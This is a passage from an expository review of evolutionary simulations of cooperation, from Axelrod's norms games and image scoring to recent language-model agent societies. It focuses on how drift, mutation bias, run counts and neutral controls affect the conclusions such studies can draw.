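Whether copying amplifies early differences depends on how newcomers choose a rule. If each copies one survivor at random, a rule used by 60 percent of survivors goes to 60 percent of newcomers on average, so its share changes only by drift. If each newcomer instead looks at three random agents and adopts the rule that most of them use, a rule at 60 percent rises to about 65 percent in the next generation and 72 percent in the one after, while a rule at 40 percent falls to 35 and then 28. The population then has a tipping point at 50 percent, even though both rules earn the same.

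Language-model newcomers might also copy the majority disproportionately often. If a model is shown six strategies, four of which open with a donation of 60 percent, it might open with 60 percent almost every time, rather than two-thirds of the time. But Arthur's adopters choose once and never leave, whereas the donor game replaces half its agents every generation, so a popular strategy stays dominant only if newcomers keep adopting it.

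### A worked example of population size

The calculation models simulations with 12 agents whose first-generation donations average 49.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points between runs, as in the five Claude runs. It assumes a tipping point at 48.5 percent, halfway between the most generous run that failed and the least generous run that succeeded, though nobody has measured one. It also assumes that agents vary independently and that the averages of many runs would follow a normal distribution.

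The tipping point is 1.1 points (about a quarter of a standard deviation) below the mean, so about 40 percent of runs start below it. In a larger population, generous and stingy founders cancel out more completely. With ten times as many agents, the standard deviation between runs falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

| Agents per run | Standard deviation between runs | Runs starting below 48.5% | Runs starting below 50.7% |
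|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.2 points | 40% | 60% |
| 120 | 1.3 points | 20% | 80% |
| 1,200 | 0.4 points | under 1% | over 99% |

In the last column, the tipping point is instead 1.1 points above the mean. Adding agents then makes a bad start more common, because nearly every run with a large population starts close to the mean, which is below the tipping point. A larger population makes runs more alike, but whether they start well or badly depends on the model's typical behaviour.

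Five runs are too few to tell which column would be closer to the truth for Claude. They are consistent with a true mean between about 44 and 55 percent and a standard deviation between about 2.5 and 12 points.

A run that starts below the tipping point can still end above it, because later generations add chance variation of their own. If distances from the tipping point grow by half each generation, and every generation adds as much random variation as the first, a little under a quarter of runs end up on the opposite side from where they began. So if 40 percent of runs fail, a researcher can't conclude that those were the 40 percent that started lowest.

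### Where language-model agents differ

In the Moran and Wright-Fisher models, each newcomer copies one parent exactly, whereas in the donor game all six newcomers read the strategies of all six survivors. If they average those strategies, runs should differ less than in those models, because no survivor gains extra imitators by chance.

Averaging also removes variety quickly. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this as an objection to Darwin, whose contemporaries thought that children were a blend of their parents. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues explain that averaging two random parents halves a trait's variance every generation, leaving about a thousandth of it after ten. Newcomers that all averaged the same six strategies would write identical ones, apart from any randomness added by their rewriting.

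But newcomers also see the survivors' scores and may follow the top scorer. If all six do, one strategy spreads from a single agent to seven of the 12 in one generation. If each newcomer picked a survivor at random, the chance of all six picking the same one would be 1 in 7,776. Since the top score partly reflects lucky pairings, following the top scorer should make runs differ more. Reading several survivors' advice can therefore lower or raise the variance between runs, depending on how the model uses it.

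Rewriting adds new variation, which should make runs differ more. Suppose each newcomer's opening donation differs from the survivors' average by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. With six newcomers among 12 agents, the population average typically shifts by about 2 points per generation. If nothing pulls it back, the averages of runs that started the same would have a standard deviation of about 6 points after nine replacements, not counting luck in who survives. In a population ten times as large, it would be about 2 points.

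Fixation is also less permanent when a language model rewrites the strategies. Traulsen and Hauert call dynamics "non-innovative" when an extinct strategy never returns. A language model can write a generous strategy for a society where nobody gives, so a run isn't necessarily stuck at either extreme.

A mutation bias that is the same in every run leaves the gaps between runs unchanged. If newcomers move towards a fixed level, such as a donation of 50 percent, the gaps shrink. If they exaggerate what they read, the gaps grow, and the population can have a tipping point even without selection.

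The worked example also treated agents as independent, although they all run on the same model. A model tends to write similar strategies in every run, which should make runs more alike. Zúñiga Bolívar measured how much cooperation rates varied among 25 strategies written with the same attitude. The score is zero when all the rates fall in the same tenth of the scale and 2.3 when they spread evenly over it. With the plainest prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.20 on average, which is roughly the score when 24 strategies cooperate at similar rates and one differs. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 1.69 after revising its strategies, so similarity varies considerably with the model and prompt.

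Runs should also differ more when agents resemble others in their own run more than agents in other runs. For example, generous donors in the first round may lead those who observe them to give more later. A larger population would still average out much of this effect, because each agent meets only one partner per round, but it would not average out an influence that reaches everyone in a run, such as a change to the model between runs. In later generations, newcomers that all read the same few strategies would share such an influence.

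Even a weak influence of this kind greatly reduces the benefit of a larger population. Suppose it produces a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents in a run, and the standard deviation between 12-agent runs is still 4.2 points. The standard deviation then falls only to 3.3 points with 120 agents and 3.2 with 1,200. About 37 percent of runs would start below the assumed tipping point at either size, whereas with independent agents the share would be 20 percent at 120 agents and under 1 percent at 1,200. A researcher could test for a common influence by running only the first generation many times with 12 agents and with 120. The spread between runs should be less than a third as large with 120 agents if the agents are independent, but most of it should remain if they share an influence.

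## How longer runs changed the results of older simulations

An early lead can determine a population's state after ten generations without determining its state after ten thousand. At the prices Vallinder and Hughes paid, a single Claude run of ten thousand generations would have cost about $10,000. Older simulations, whose agents consist of a few numbers, need so little computation that they can run for a million generations. When researchers ran Axelrod's models of social norms for that long, one of his two main conclusions held and the other reversed.

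### The norms game

Axelrod wanted to know whether a norm of cooperation survives if people can punish those who break it. His simulation has 20 agents, each with two traits, boldness and vengefulness, which range from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh. In each round, each agent gets one opportunity to defect. For each opportunity, the program draws a number *S* between 0 and 1, the chance that any particular agent would see the defection. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than *S*. A defector gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Anyone who sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to their own vengefulness. Each punishment takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher.

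After four rounds, agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The program stores an agent's traits as six binary digits, each with a 1 percent chance of flipping when copied, so a population of 20 has about one mutation per generation.

Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations and got three different outcomes, which Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues describe in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* (2010). Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, so the norm had collapsed. Two ended with little of either trait, and one ended with high vengefulness and very low boldness, so the norm was established. Axelrod concluded that the norm would usually collapse in the long run, although it had done so in only two of his five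 runs.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reimplemented Axelrod's norms model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm collapsed in almost every run. Outcomes were still mixed early on, so it isn't surprising that Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations gave different results.

The norm collapses because punishers alone bear the burden of enforcing it. If the other 19 agents always defect, an agent that punishes every defection it sees loses 19 points per round on average. Forgiving agents avoid this loss and leave more offspring, and once vengefulness is low enough, bold agents score higher. Galan and Izquierdo also analysed a simplified mathematical version of the game. Its only evolutionarily stable state, meaning one that no single mutant can invade, has full boldness and no vengefulness.

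Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the 100-generation experiment ten times. Seven runs ended with low boldness and low vengefulness. Such a population looks cooperative because hardly anyone defects, but nobody would punish a defector. Another run was in this state until about generation 60, when a mutation made one agent much bolder. Nobody punished it, and its descendants took over. Anyone who had measured only the defection rate at generation 50 would have counted that run as a success. When they extended the game to a million generations, all ten runs collapsed.

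### Metanorms

Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents can also punish those who see a defection and don't punish it. Each of the other 18 agents notices this failure to punish with the same probability *S* and punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The punished agent again loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. All five runs of 100 generations ended with the norm established, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms "can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough".

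Galan and Izquierdo found the same result at generation 100 in almost all of their 1,000 runs. But more runs collapsed as the simulations continued. By generation one million, nearly 70 percent had collapsed, according to Mahmoud and colleagues.

Axelrod's conclusion about norms therefore held, although his five runs disagreed. All five of his metanorms runs agreed, but their result held only in the short run. More runs of 100 generations would have strengthened the evidence about norms, but for metanorms they would only have made him more confident in a result that doesn't last.

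The late collapse happens because agents rarely defect once the norm is established. If everyone is fully vengeful, a defector gains 3 points and the others lose 1 each, which puts it 4 points ahead. Each of the 19 others sees and punishes the defection with probability *S*, so on average the defector loses 171*S* points and each of the others loses 2*S*. This reduces the defector's lead by 169*S*. The defector therefore comes out ahead only if *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4 percent, which is the boldness Galan and Izquierdo calculated for the stable cooperative state.

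Axelrod's program allows boldness only in steps of one seventh, so it can fall to exactly zero. At zero boldness, nobody defects and nobody punishes, so all agents score zero whatever their vengefulness. Selection therefore doesn't affect vengefulness, which drifts. If it is still high when the next bold mutant appears, the others punish the mutant and the norm survives; otherwise, the mutant prospers and the norm collapses.

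Galan and Izquierdo then varied the settings. These experiments ran for up to 200,000 generations.

| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent | The norm collapses much sooner and the collapse is more stable |
| Punishment for failing to punish, and its cost, divided by ten | The norm collapses quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm is established in almost all runs |
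| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | The norm collapses quickly and almost always |

Galan and Izquierdo consider the reduced punishments more realistic. In the original game, an agent can gain at most 3 points per round by defecting but could in principle lose 3,078 by failing to punish others. People may complain to someone who is late for a meeting, but they seldom complain as much to colleagues who let the lateness pass. Mahmoud and colleagues found this test less informative, since agents that lose 2 points when they punish and only 0.9 when caught not punishing have little reason to punish.

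A larger reward for defecting protects the norm because a few slightly bold agents can then survive. With a gain of 10, defecting is worthwhile whenever *S* is below 11/169, or 6.5 percent. An agent with a boldness of one seventh then scores only about 0.15 points per round less than fully vengeful agents that never defect, compared with 1.15 points less in the original game. The bold agents' defections give others occasions to punish, and forgiving agents get caught and punished too, so vengefulness can't drift down without being punished.

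The last change in the table makes drift stronger. The program picks two agents at random, copies the one with the higher score, and repeats this 20 times. If all scores are equal, each new agent gets a random parent, and the population loses about 5 percent of its variety per generation, compared with about 2.6 percent under Galan and Izquierdo's version of Axelrod's rule.

### A rule for ties

The reply by Mahmoud and colleagues concerned the same situation, in which all agents score zero. The average and standard deviation are then also zero, so every agent technically scores one standard deviation above the average and earns two offspring. Axelrod hadn't specified how his program brought the population back to 20. Galan and Izquierdo's program created 40 offspring and removed half at random.

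Mahmoud and colleagues argued that doubling every agent when all scores are tied serves no purpose, because the rule was meant to favour agents with better scores. In their version, each agent leaves one offspring in a tie. No agent is removed by chance, so vengefulness changes only by mutation until an agent defects. They ran this version 1,000 times for a million generations, and the norm collapsed in 128 runs, or 13 percent.

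One generation from a run that used the original tie rule illustrates the difference. Before the random removal, eleven agents had a vengefulness of 1, four had 0.8 and five had 0. Afterward, the numbers were seven, five and eight, and the average had fallen from 0.71 to 0.55. That drop was unusually large, since random removal from this starting point typically shifts the average by about 0.07 in either direction. But over hundreds of thousands of generations, several large drops in a row become likely.

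Galan and Izquierdo warned in a footnote that treating ties differently could significantly change the long-term results. The same caution applies to the donor game, since a published description can easily omit how the program handles ties.

The lower figure only partly supports Axelrod's conclusion, because a million generations may be too short to show the long-run outcome in this version of the game. If populations collapsed at a constant rate and never recovered, half would collapse within about 5 million generations.

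Mahmoud and colleagues also found a more complicated effect of mutation. At a mutation rate of 0.1 percent, 20 of 50 runs collapsed within 400,000 generations, while none did at 0.01 percent. In a further series with ten runs at each rate, collapse was most common at around 0.5 percent, where eight runs collapsed. With only ten runs, the true share could plausibly be between about 44 and 97 percent, so the location of the peak is uncertain. They leave open exactly how the mutation rate relates to collapse.

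A possible explanation is that a bold mutant can end a norm that nobody would defend, but frequent bold mutants keep vengefulness useful. When mutations are extremely rare and ties no longer cause drift, vengefulness hardly changes, and even 400,000 generations may be too few for the norm to collapse.

### When the starting point stops mattering

Axelrod's phrase about favourable initial conditions describes path dependence. The description is accurate for the first few hundred generations, but the mathematics of his model rules out permanent path dependence.

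The model is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. If a state lists the strategy of each of the 20 agents, there are 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible states. Mutation can turn any strategy into any other in a single copying step, so the population can move between any two states in one generation. The chance that all 120 binary digits flip at once is only 1 in 10²⁴⁰, but any chance above zero is enough to make the process ergodic, which means its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on its first generation.

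Every state keeps recurring, so an established norm will eventually collapse and later return. *Axelrod's metanorms models* adds that a single long enough simulation shows what proportion of its time the population spends in each state. A thousand runs observed very late would give the same proportions.

Without mutation, a population whose agents all share one strategy keeps it permanently, because no other can appear. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the metanorms game this way 50 times, for a million generations each. They had expected the norm to be established every time, but some runs ended with high boldness as well as high vengefulness. The founders' random traits largely determined the outcome, which was settled within the first generation, so running the simulation longer did not change it.

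Language models also keep producing new strategies, so their populations resemble the version of the simulation with mutation. Even so, the founders' influence could last longer than any practical experiment.

Galan and Izquierdo consider the objection that such distant results may not matter, since real societies may change their rules long before a simulation reaches its long-run behaviour. They reply that Axelrod's model doesn't specify how much real time a generation represents. They add that a short simulation can show whether metanorms delay the collapse of a norm, but only a long one can show whether they prevent it. A delay may be all that matters to a company that replaces its agents' model every year, but a claim that a model builds lasting cooperation needs evidence from long runs.

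### How long a population can wait

Economists developed a theory of these long waits in the early 1990s. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied finite populations in which successful strategies spread and mutations keep occurring. Many games have several equilibria, and a population without mutations can stay in whichever it reaches first. If mutations continue, far fewer equilibria remain in the long run. Other economists reached a similar result for players who know only part of what others have done and sometimes make mistakes.

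In a game with two stable states, the time a population takes to switch from one to the other depends on how many agents must deviate at once. Suppose that 12 free riders return to free riding if three or fewer of them try cooperation, but all become cooperative if at least four try it in the same generation. If each agent deviates with a probability of 5 percent, independently of the others, the chance of at least four deviations is 0.22 percent per generation. The switch then takes about 450 generations on average, and a ten-generation run has about a 2 percent chance of including it. The chance that at least one of five such runs includes it is 11 percent. A researcher would probably see free riding persist in all five runs and could easily conclude that it is permanent.

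The wait is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Agents | Deviations needed | Chance that each agent deviates | Average wait in generations | Chance of a switch within ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 10% | 39 | 23% |
| 12 | 4 | 5% | 450 | 2% |
| 12 | 4 | 2% | 14,400 | 0.07% |
| 24 | 8 | 5% | 72,000 | 0.01% |

In the last row, a third of the population still has to deviate, but the wait is 160 times as long as with 12 agents. A larger population therefore also stays longer in whichever state it reaches.

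Suppose that cooperation is slightly more robust, so that leaving it takes five deviations among 12 agents while leaving free riding still takes four. With a 5 percent chance of deviating, cooperation lasts about 5,400 generations on average and free riding about 450. Over a very long run, the population would be cooperative about 92 percent of the time. With a 2 percent chance, the share rises to 97 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as deviations become rarer. Mailath and colleagues use this limit to single out one state. But the rarer deviations are, the longer the population takes to reach these long-run shares. If half of all runs started in each state, the split would still be almost even after ten generations.

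The ranking can reverse if agents deviate more often in one state than in the other. If the probability of deviating is 10 percent in the cooperative state and 5 percent in the free-riding state, cooperation lasts only about 230 generations on average, and the population is cooperative about a third of the time. A language model could well behave like this, because the strategies it reads influence what it writes. Predicting the long-run outcome therefore requires measuring how often newcomers deviate in each state, as well as knowing the payoffs.

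Real waits could also be much shorter than the table suggests. Agents that run on the same model may deviate together, for instance if all the newcomers read the same unusual sentence. Deviations also don't have to happen at the same time if selection removes them slowly or not at all. In the metanorms game, vengefulness could fall gradually over many generations because it made no difference to anyone's score, and a single bold mutant could then cause the norm to collapse.

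### Image scoring in small groups

Later researchers also questioned the simulations that produced the image-scoring rule, under which agents help those who have helped others. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), Nowak and Sigmund argued that selection can favour such a rule even if two individuals never meet again.

Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, started from the puzzle that image scorers had been the most successful agents in simulations, even though analysis showed that no individual had an interest in using the image-scoring rule. An agent's chance of receiving help depends on its own score. When it refuses to help someone with a bad score, it keeps the payoff it would have given up by helping but lowers its own score, even if the refusal was justified. It would therefore do better to protect its own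 score and ignore the recipient's.

The earlier simulations followed one small group without migration. Leimar and Hammerstein instead simulated a set of groups that exchanged members, which let them examine the role of drift. Image scoring succeeded only if drift was very strong or helping reduced the helper's fitness very little; otherwise, selection eliminated it.

In the Moran process, group size strongly affects whether a slightly harmful strategy can take over. Suppose a single agent has a strategy that makes it reproduce 1 percent more slowly than the others. In a group of 12, that strategy is still 95 percent as likely to take over as a neutral one. That figure falls to 58 percent in a group of 100 and 0.04 percent in a group of 1,000. A simulation of one small group can therefore make a slightly harmful strategy look successful, and running it for longer doesn't remove the problem,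 because drift remains just as strong in every generation.

Leimar and Hammerstein found that a rule based on "standing", which treats a refusal to help a free rider as justified, usually beats image scoring. *A tale of two defectors* supports them with an analysis showing that if agents sometimes make errors, image scoring can't sustain indirect reciprocity, but the standing rule can be stable. Standing requires more information, however, because an observer has to know the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action.

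People and language models may still use image scoring. In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) note that two earlier experiments with people had results compatible with it, and that the new analysis assumed a different population structure. Hughes suspected that Claude agents also fail to recognise justified refusals. If so, he and Vallinder tested a rule much like image scoring, and did so in isolated populations of 12, where drift is strong and the rule's weakness is easy to miss.

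### Cycles

Some populations never settle, however long the simulation runs. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, studied three strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: always defect, always cooperate, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. In their finite populations, tit-for-tat players replaced defectors, unconditional cooperators replaced tit-for-tat players, and defectors then replaced the cooperators.

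*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains the steps of this cycle for a population of 100 in which players sometimes make mistakes. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors has a 1.3 percent chance of taking over, compared with 1 percent for a neutral strategy. It can spread because defectors can't exploit it for long and it does well against other tit-for-tat players. But when one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they can retaliate against each other for many rounds. Unconditional cooperators avoid this retaliation and take over. They have no defence against defectors, so defectors take over again and the cycle restarts.

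The first step alone can take a long time. At a success rate of 1.3 percent, an average of about 77 tit-for-tat mutants must appear before one takes over. If one appeared every ten generations, the defectors would last about 770 generations.

Imhof and colleagues found that the population can spend almost all of its time at tit-for-tat, even though universal defection is the only one of the three uniform populations in which any player who switches strategy does strictly worse. The strategy that resists a single switch is therefore not necessarily the most common one in the long run, and a ten-generation run may not identify either. It could begin among defectors and show no change, cover a period when tit-for-tat is spreading, or begin among unconditional cooperators and show a collapse.

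The cycle also depends on which strategies mutation can produce. Most such models assume that every mutation is equally likely. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) replaced this assumption with other plausible patterns in two well-known models, one of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and one of costly punishment, and both then produced less cooperation. A language model's mutation bias could change its long-run behaviour in the same way.

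Another possible explanation for runs that end in opposite states is that they reached different points of the same cycle, in which case their early histories decided only the timing. The crashes in Vallinder and Hughes's Gemini runs could be part of such a cycle, with selfish newcomers taking over from generous agents much as defectors take over from unconditional cooperators. Continuing the runs would help distinguish these explanations. In a cycle, the collapsed populations should recover and the cooperative ones should eventually fail, whereas populations on opposite sides of a tipping point should mostly stay in their current states.

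## Later language-model studies with more runs or a neutral control

Several language-model studies since 2025 have used many more runs than Vallinder and Hughes, who used five per model. The studies with the most runs use a design that needs less compute because the model does all its work before the simulation starts. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write strategies, converted these into short programs, and simulated populations of the programs. Zúñiga Bolívar extended this work to newer models. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took the same approach with populations of 512.

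In other studies, the model keeps writing or deciding during every run, as in the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), agents share restaurant bills. In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), agents play Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies.

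| Study | Models | Agents | Length of a run | Independent runs | What each run samples afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | Until one attitude is left | 100 per condition | Matches, births and deaths, using a fixed set of 25 strategies per attitude |
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 8 | 10 rounds | 1 per condition | The model's decisions, and who copies whom |
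| Willis and colleagues (2026) | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini | 512 | 2,000 generations | 100 per condition | Groups, copying and mutation, using a fixed set of 512 strategies per model and attitude |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini | 12 | Until one attitude is left | 500 per condition | Matches, births and deaths, using a fixed set of 25 strategies per attitude |
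| Pilgrim and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 25 rounds | 10 per condition | All founding prompts, answers and rewrites |
| Huang and Xiao | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 to 100 | Up to 60 generations | 2 or 3 in most conditions, 1 at 70 players | All statements, votes and notes |

If a model writes new strategies in every run, the spread between runs includes chance differences in what it wrote. Chance also affects what goes into a stored set of strategies, but if all runs draw on the same set, the spread between them doesn't measure that effect.

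Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran their restaurant simulation once per condition, so their results can't show how much outcomes vary between runs. In the simulation, agents choose a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill. "Cooperator-punishers" order the cheap meal and punish anyone who doesn't, and "moralists" also punish those who fail to punish. When a punishment reduced the target's payoff by three times as much as the punisher's, moralists took over one starting population but shared the other with cooperator-punishers. When it reduced the target's payoff by six times as much, the two populations swapped outcomes. Once nobody orders the expensive meal, both strategies earn the same, so drift could decide how many agents use each. They call for more systematic testing, though each simulation took about two and a half hours.

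### The arithmetic market and its neutral control

Pilgrim and colleagues gave each of their 20 agents a different system prompt, the instructions a model reads before every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the founders' prompts by rewriting one short original. In each round, all agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

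A wrong answer cost 500 units in the accuracy market and nothing in the token market, where the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote. A newcomer replaced each bankrupt agent, with a rewritten version of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors. Agents never learned the payment rule or their results, so they couldn't adapt on purpose.

The neutral control had no payments, and the program replaced two agents at random after each round. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

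| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with surviving descendants | Final share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because agents that write less also work through fewer of the steps needed to get the answer right. Selection for short answers therefore changed a trait that the market didn't reward or penalize.

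In the neutral control, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without selection. Drift should roughly cancel out over many runs, so a consistent rise would point to mutation bias. Judging from the test statistic, accuracy rose in seven or eight of the ten runs, fell in one or two, and stayed the same in one. If rises and falls were equally likely, a result at least this one-sided would occur about 4 percent of the time (p = 0.039).

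Pilgrim and colleagues ran twelve tests, which makes false alarms more likely. Correcting for this tripled the p-value to 0.117, so they report no significant change but say they can't rule out some mutation bias. They are right to be cautious, because ten runs can easily miss a real bias and the best estimate here is still 29 points. Token use also rose, which suggests that Claude tends to elaborate when it rewrites a short prompt.

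The neutral control changes which market seems to have had the larger effect. From the first round to the last, accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market and fell by 27 in the token market. Compared with the control in the last round, accuracy was 27 points higher in the accuracy market and 57 points lower in the token market. If the bias acted equally everywhere, it accounted for about half of the rise in the accuracy market, and selection in the token market lowered accuracy despite it.

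The bias probably didn't affect all the conditions equally, though. The program replaced about 19 agents per run in the accuracy market and 48 in the neutral control. If each rewrite adds a little elaboration, the control overstates how much the bias contributed in the accuracy market. Pilgrim and colleagues set the control's replacement rate to match or exceed the rates in both markets, so it was close to the token market's rate but far above the accuracy market's.

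Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the control (p = 0.041 after correction), but token use was not (p = 0.212). Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection and leave open why agents in the accuracy market wrote more.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder. Twenty agents with one recent ancestor are much closer to one observation than to 20, so Pilgrim and colleagues used one average per run. Treating the 200 agents of the neutral control as independent would have given the rise from 38 to 67 percent a p-value below one in a hundred million.

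None of the neutral runs ended with descendants of only one founder. Random replacement at that rate should leave about six founding lineages after 25 rounds, close to the observed 6.7, and would take about 175 rounds on average to leave only one. The token market therefore lost lineages far faster than it would have through drift alone.

Token use nevertheless fell in all ten token-market runs. Chance may have strongly influenced which founder's descendants took over, but selection pushed the populations in the same direction whatever their ancestry. Losing almost all lineages therefore doesn't make a run's behaviour unpredictable if many founders could have produced the same behaviour.

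Pilgrim and colleagues tuned the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot, and used only one model. They present the experiment as a demonstration that such evolution can happen, so it doesn't show how often it would happen under other settings.

### A neutral control for the donor game

The same control would address the main gap in Vallinder and Hughes's explanation of why Claude's donations rose, even though the arithmetic market isn't a cooperation game. A researcher could create 12 founders and start two populations from identical copies of them. The six richest agents would survive each generation in one population, and six randomly chosen agents would survive in the other. Any luck in the founders' strategies would then affect both populations equally.

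The donor game needs one more precaution, since newcomers read the survivors' scores as well as their strategies. If the program removed agents at random but still displayed true scores, newcomers could follow the richest agent's advice, and successful strategies would still spread. Shuffling the scores among the survivors would prevent this. The two choices give four versions of the experiment:

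| | Newcomers see true scores | Newcomers see shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|
| The six richest survive | Selection through survival and through copying, plus mutation bias | Selection through survival, plus mutation bias |
| Six random agents survive | Selection through copying, plus mutation bias | Mutation bias only |

Drift occurs in all four versions. If donations rose from 50 to 70 percent in the original version and from 50 to 65 percent in the fully neutral one, mutation bias could account for 15 of the 20 points. If the neutral populations instead reached 75 percent, selection would be reducing donations.

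The spread between runs would be as informative as the average. If neutral populations also split into generous and selfish ones, selection isn't needed to explain why runs end in opposite states. If only the populations under selection split, payoff differences are probably amplifying early leads.

Mutation bias would also be a broader category here than in the arithmetic market. Donor-game agents know the rules and reason about what might succeed, so newcomers may improve a strategy deliberately. The control would not distinguish deliberate improvement from an automatic tendency to raise numbers. A researcher could separate the two by asking the model to reword strategies without describing the game.

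The wording of the request may matter too. Pilgrim and colleagues used a single instruction, which allowed the model to add or remove sentences and constraints. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of language models that repeatedly rewrite computer programs, tested 50 versions of its rewriting instruction. It applied each version to three starting programs, producing 150 chains of 300 rewrites each. Every valid rewrite became the starting point for the next, so there was no selection. Another 150 chains used conventional random mutation for comparison. Applying the same procedure to donor strategies would measure the bias without simulating any games.

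### Five hundred runs with the same strategies

Willis and colleagues (2025) asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent inherits only an attitude, their term for the instruction to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and draws a random strategy from the 25 for that attitude before every match. The 12 agents all play each other, and a Moran process then replaces one agent's attitude with a copy of another's until all 12 have the same one. There is no mutation, so a lost attitude never returns.

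Zúñiga Bolívar applied this method to four newer models with 500 runs in each of 48 conditions. That makes 24,000 runs, although the paper's conclusion gives 4,800. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents. The strategies came from a plain prompt, a prompt that disguised the game as a real-world situation, or the model's revision of the strategies it wrote for the plain prompt.

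| Model | Balanced start: plain | Balanced start: disguised | Balanced start: revised | Aggressive majority: plain | Aggressive majority: disguised | Aggressive majority: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 5 | 23 | 12 | 32 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 24 | 21 | 24 | 65 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 19 | 27 | 36 | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 12 | 4 | 22 | 46 | 28 |
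| Drift alone | 33 | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

The balanced populations began with four agents of each attitude. The others began with eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind. Aggression did worse than it would under drift in every column, sometimes only slightly. It did better when agents had a 10 percent chance of doing the opposite of what they intended. With these errors and an initial aggressive majority, 52 to 77 percent of runs ended aggressive.

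Zúñiga Bolívar gives more weight to the finding that cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the 12 balanced conditions without errors. This count is less informative because the cooperative and neutral strategies often behave alike. With Claude's plain strategies, the two kinds cooperated with each other in at least 99 percent of rounds and earned nearly the same. Each took over in about 49 percent of runs, close to what would be expected from drift.

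Five hundred runs are enough to measure run-to-run variance well. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's plain strategies started with an aggressive majority, 36 percent of runs ended aggressive, 32 percent cooperative and 32 percent neutral, even though all these runs had the same starting population, stored strategies and rules. A single run would therefore show almost nothing about the simulation's usual outcome.

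With 100 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's populations had seemed more likely to end up cooperative when agents made mistakes, but with 500 runs they were 6 percentage points less likely to.

But all 500 runs use the same 75 strategies. Repeating the runs gives precise percentages for those strategies only. If Gemini had written another 75 with the same prompts, the percentages might have been different, and no number of repeated runs can show by how much.

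Suppose, for instance, that the share of aggressive takeovers averages 14 percent over all the sets a model might write, with a standard deviation of 10 points between sets. An estimate from one set would then typically be about 10 points off, whether it used 500 runs or 5,000. Dividing 500 runs evenly among ten sets would reduce the typical error to about 3.5 points.

The same problem affects the significance tests. Zúñiga Bolívar compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's 14 percent with GPT-5.4 Mini's 2 percent and found a p-value below one in ten billion. The test treats the 500 runs as independent observations, which is correct for comparing these two sets of strategies. But a comparison of the models themselves has only one set of strategies per model. The paper acknowledges this by describing its conclusions as confirmed only within the strategies tested.

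A correction to the paper shows that the stored strategies can affect the result. In the first version, two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets had only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. After Zúñiga Bolívar generated complete sets and repeated the simulations, the most common outcome for the revised strategies changed from neutral to cooperative. Comparing sets of the same size would have been a cleaner test, since a set of seven can differ greatly from a set of 75 just because it is small.

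Willis and colleagues (2025) stored strategies because running code written by a language model can be unsafe, and they checked every program by hand. New sets would require more checking, but the plain version needs only about 150 model calls per set, 75 to write the strategies and 75 to turn them into code.

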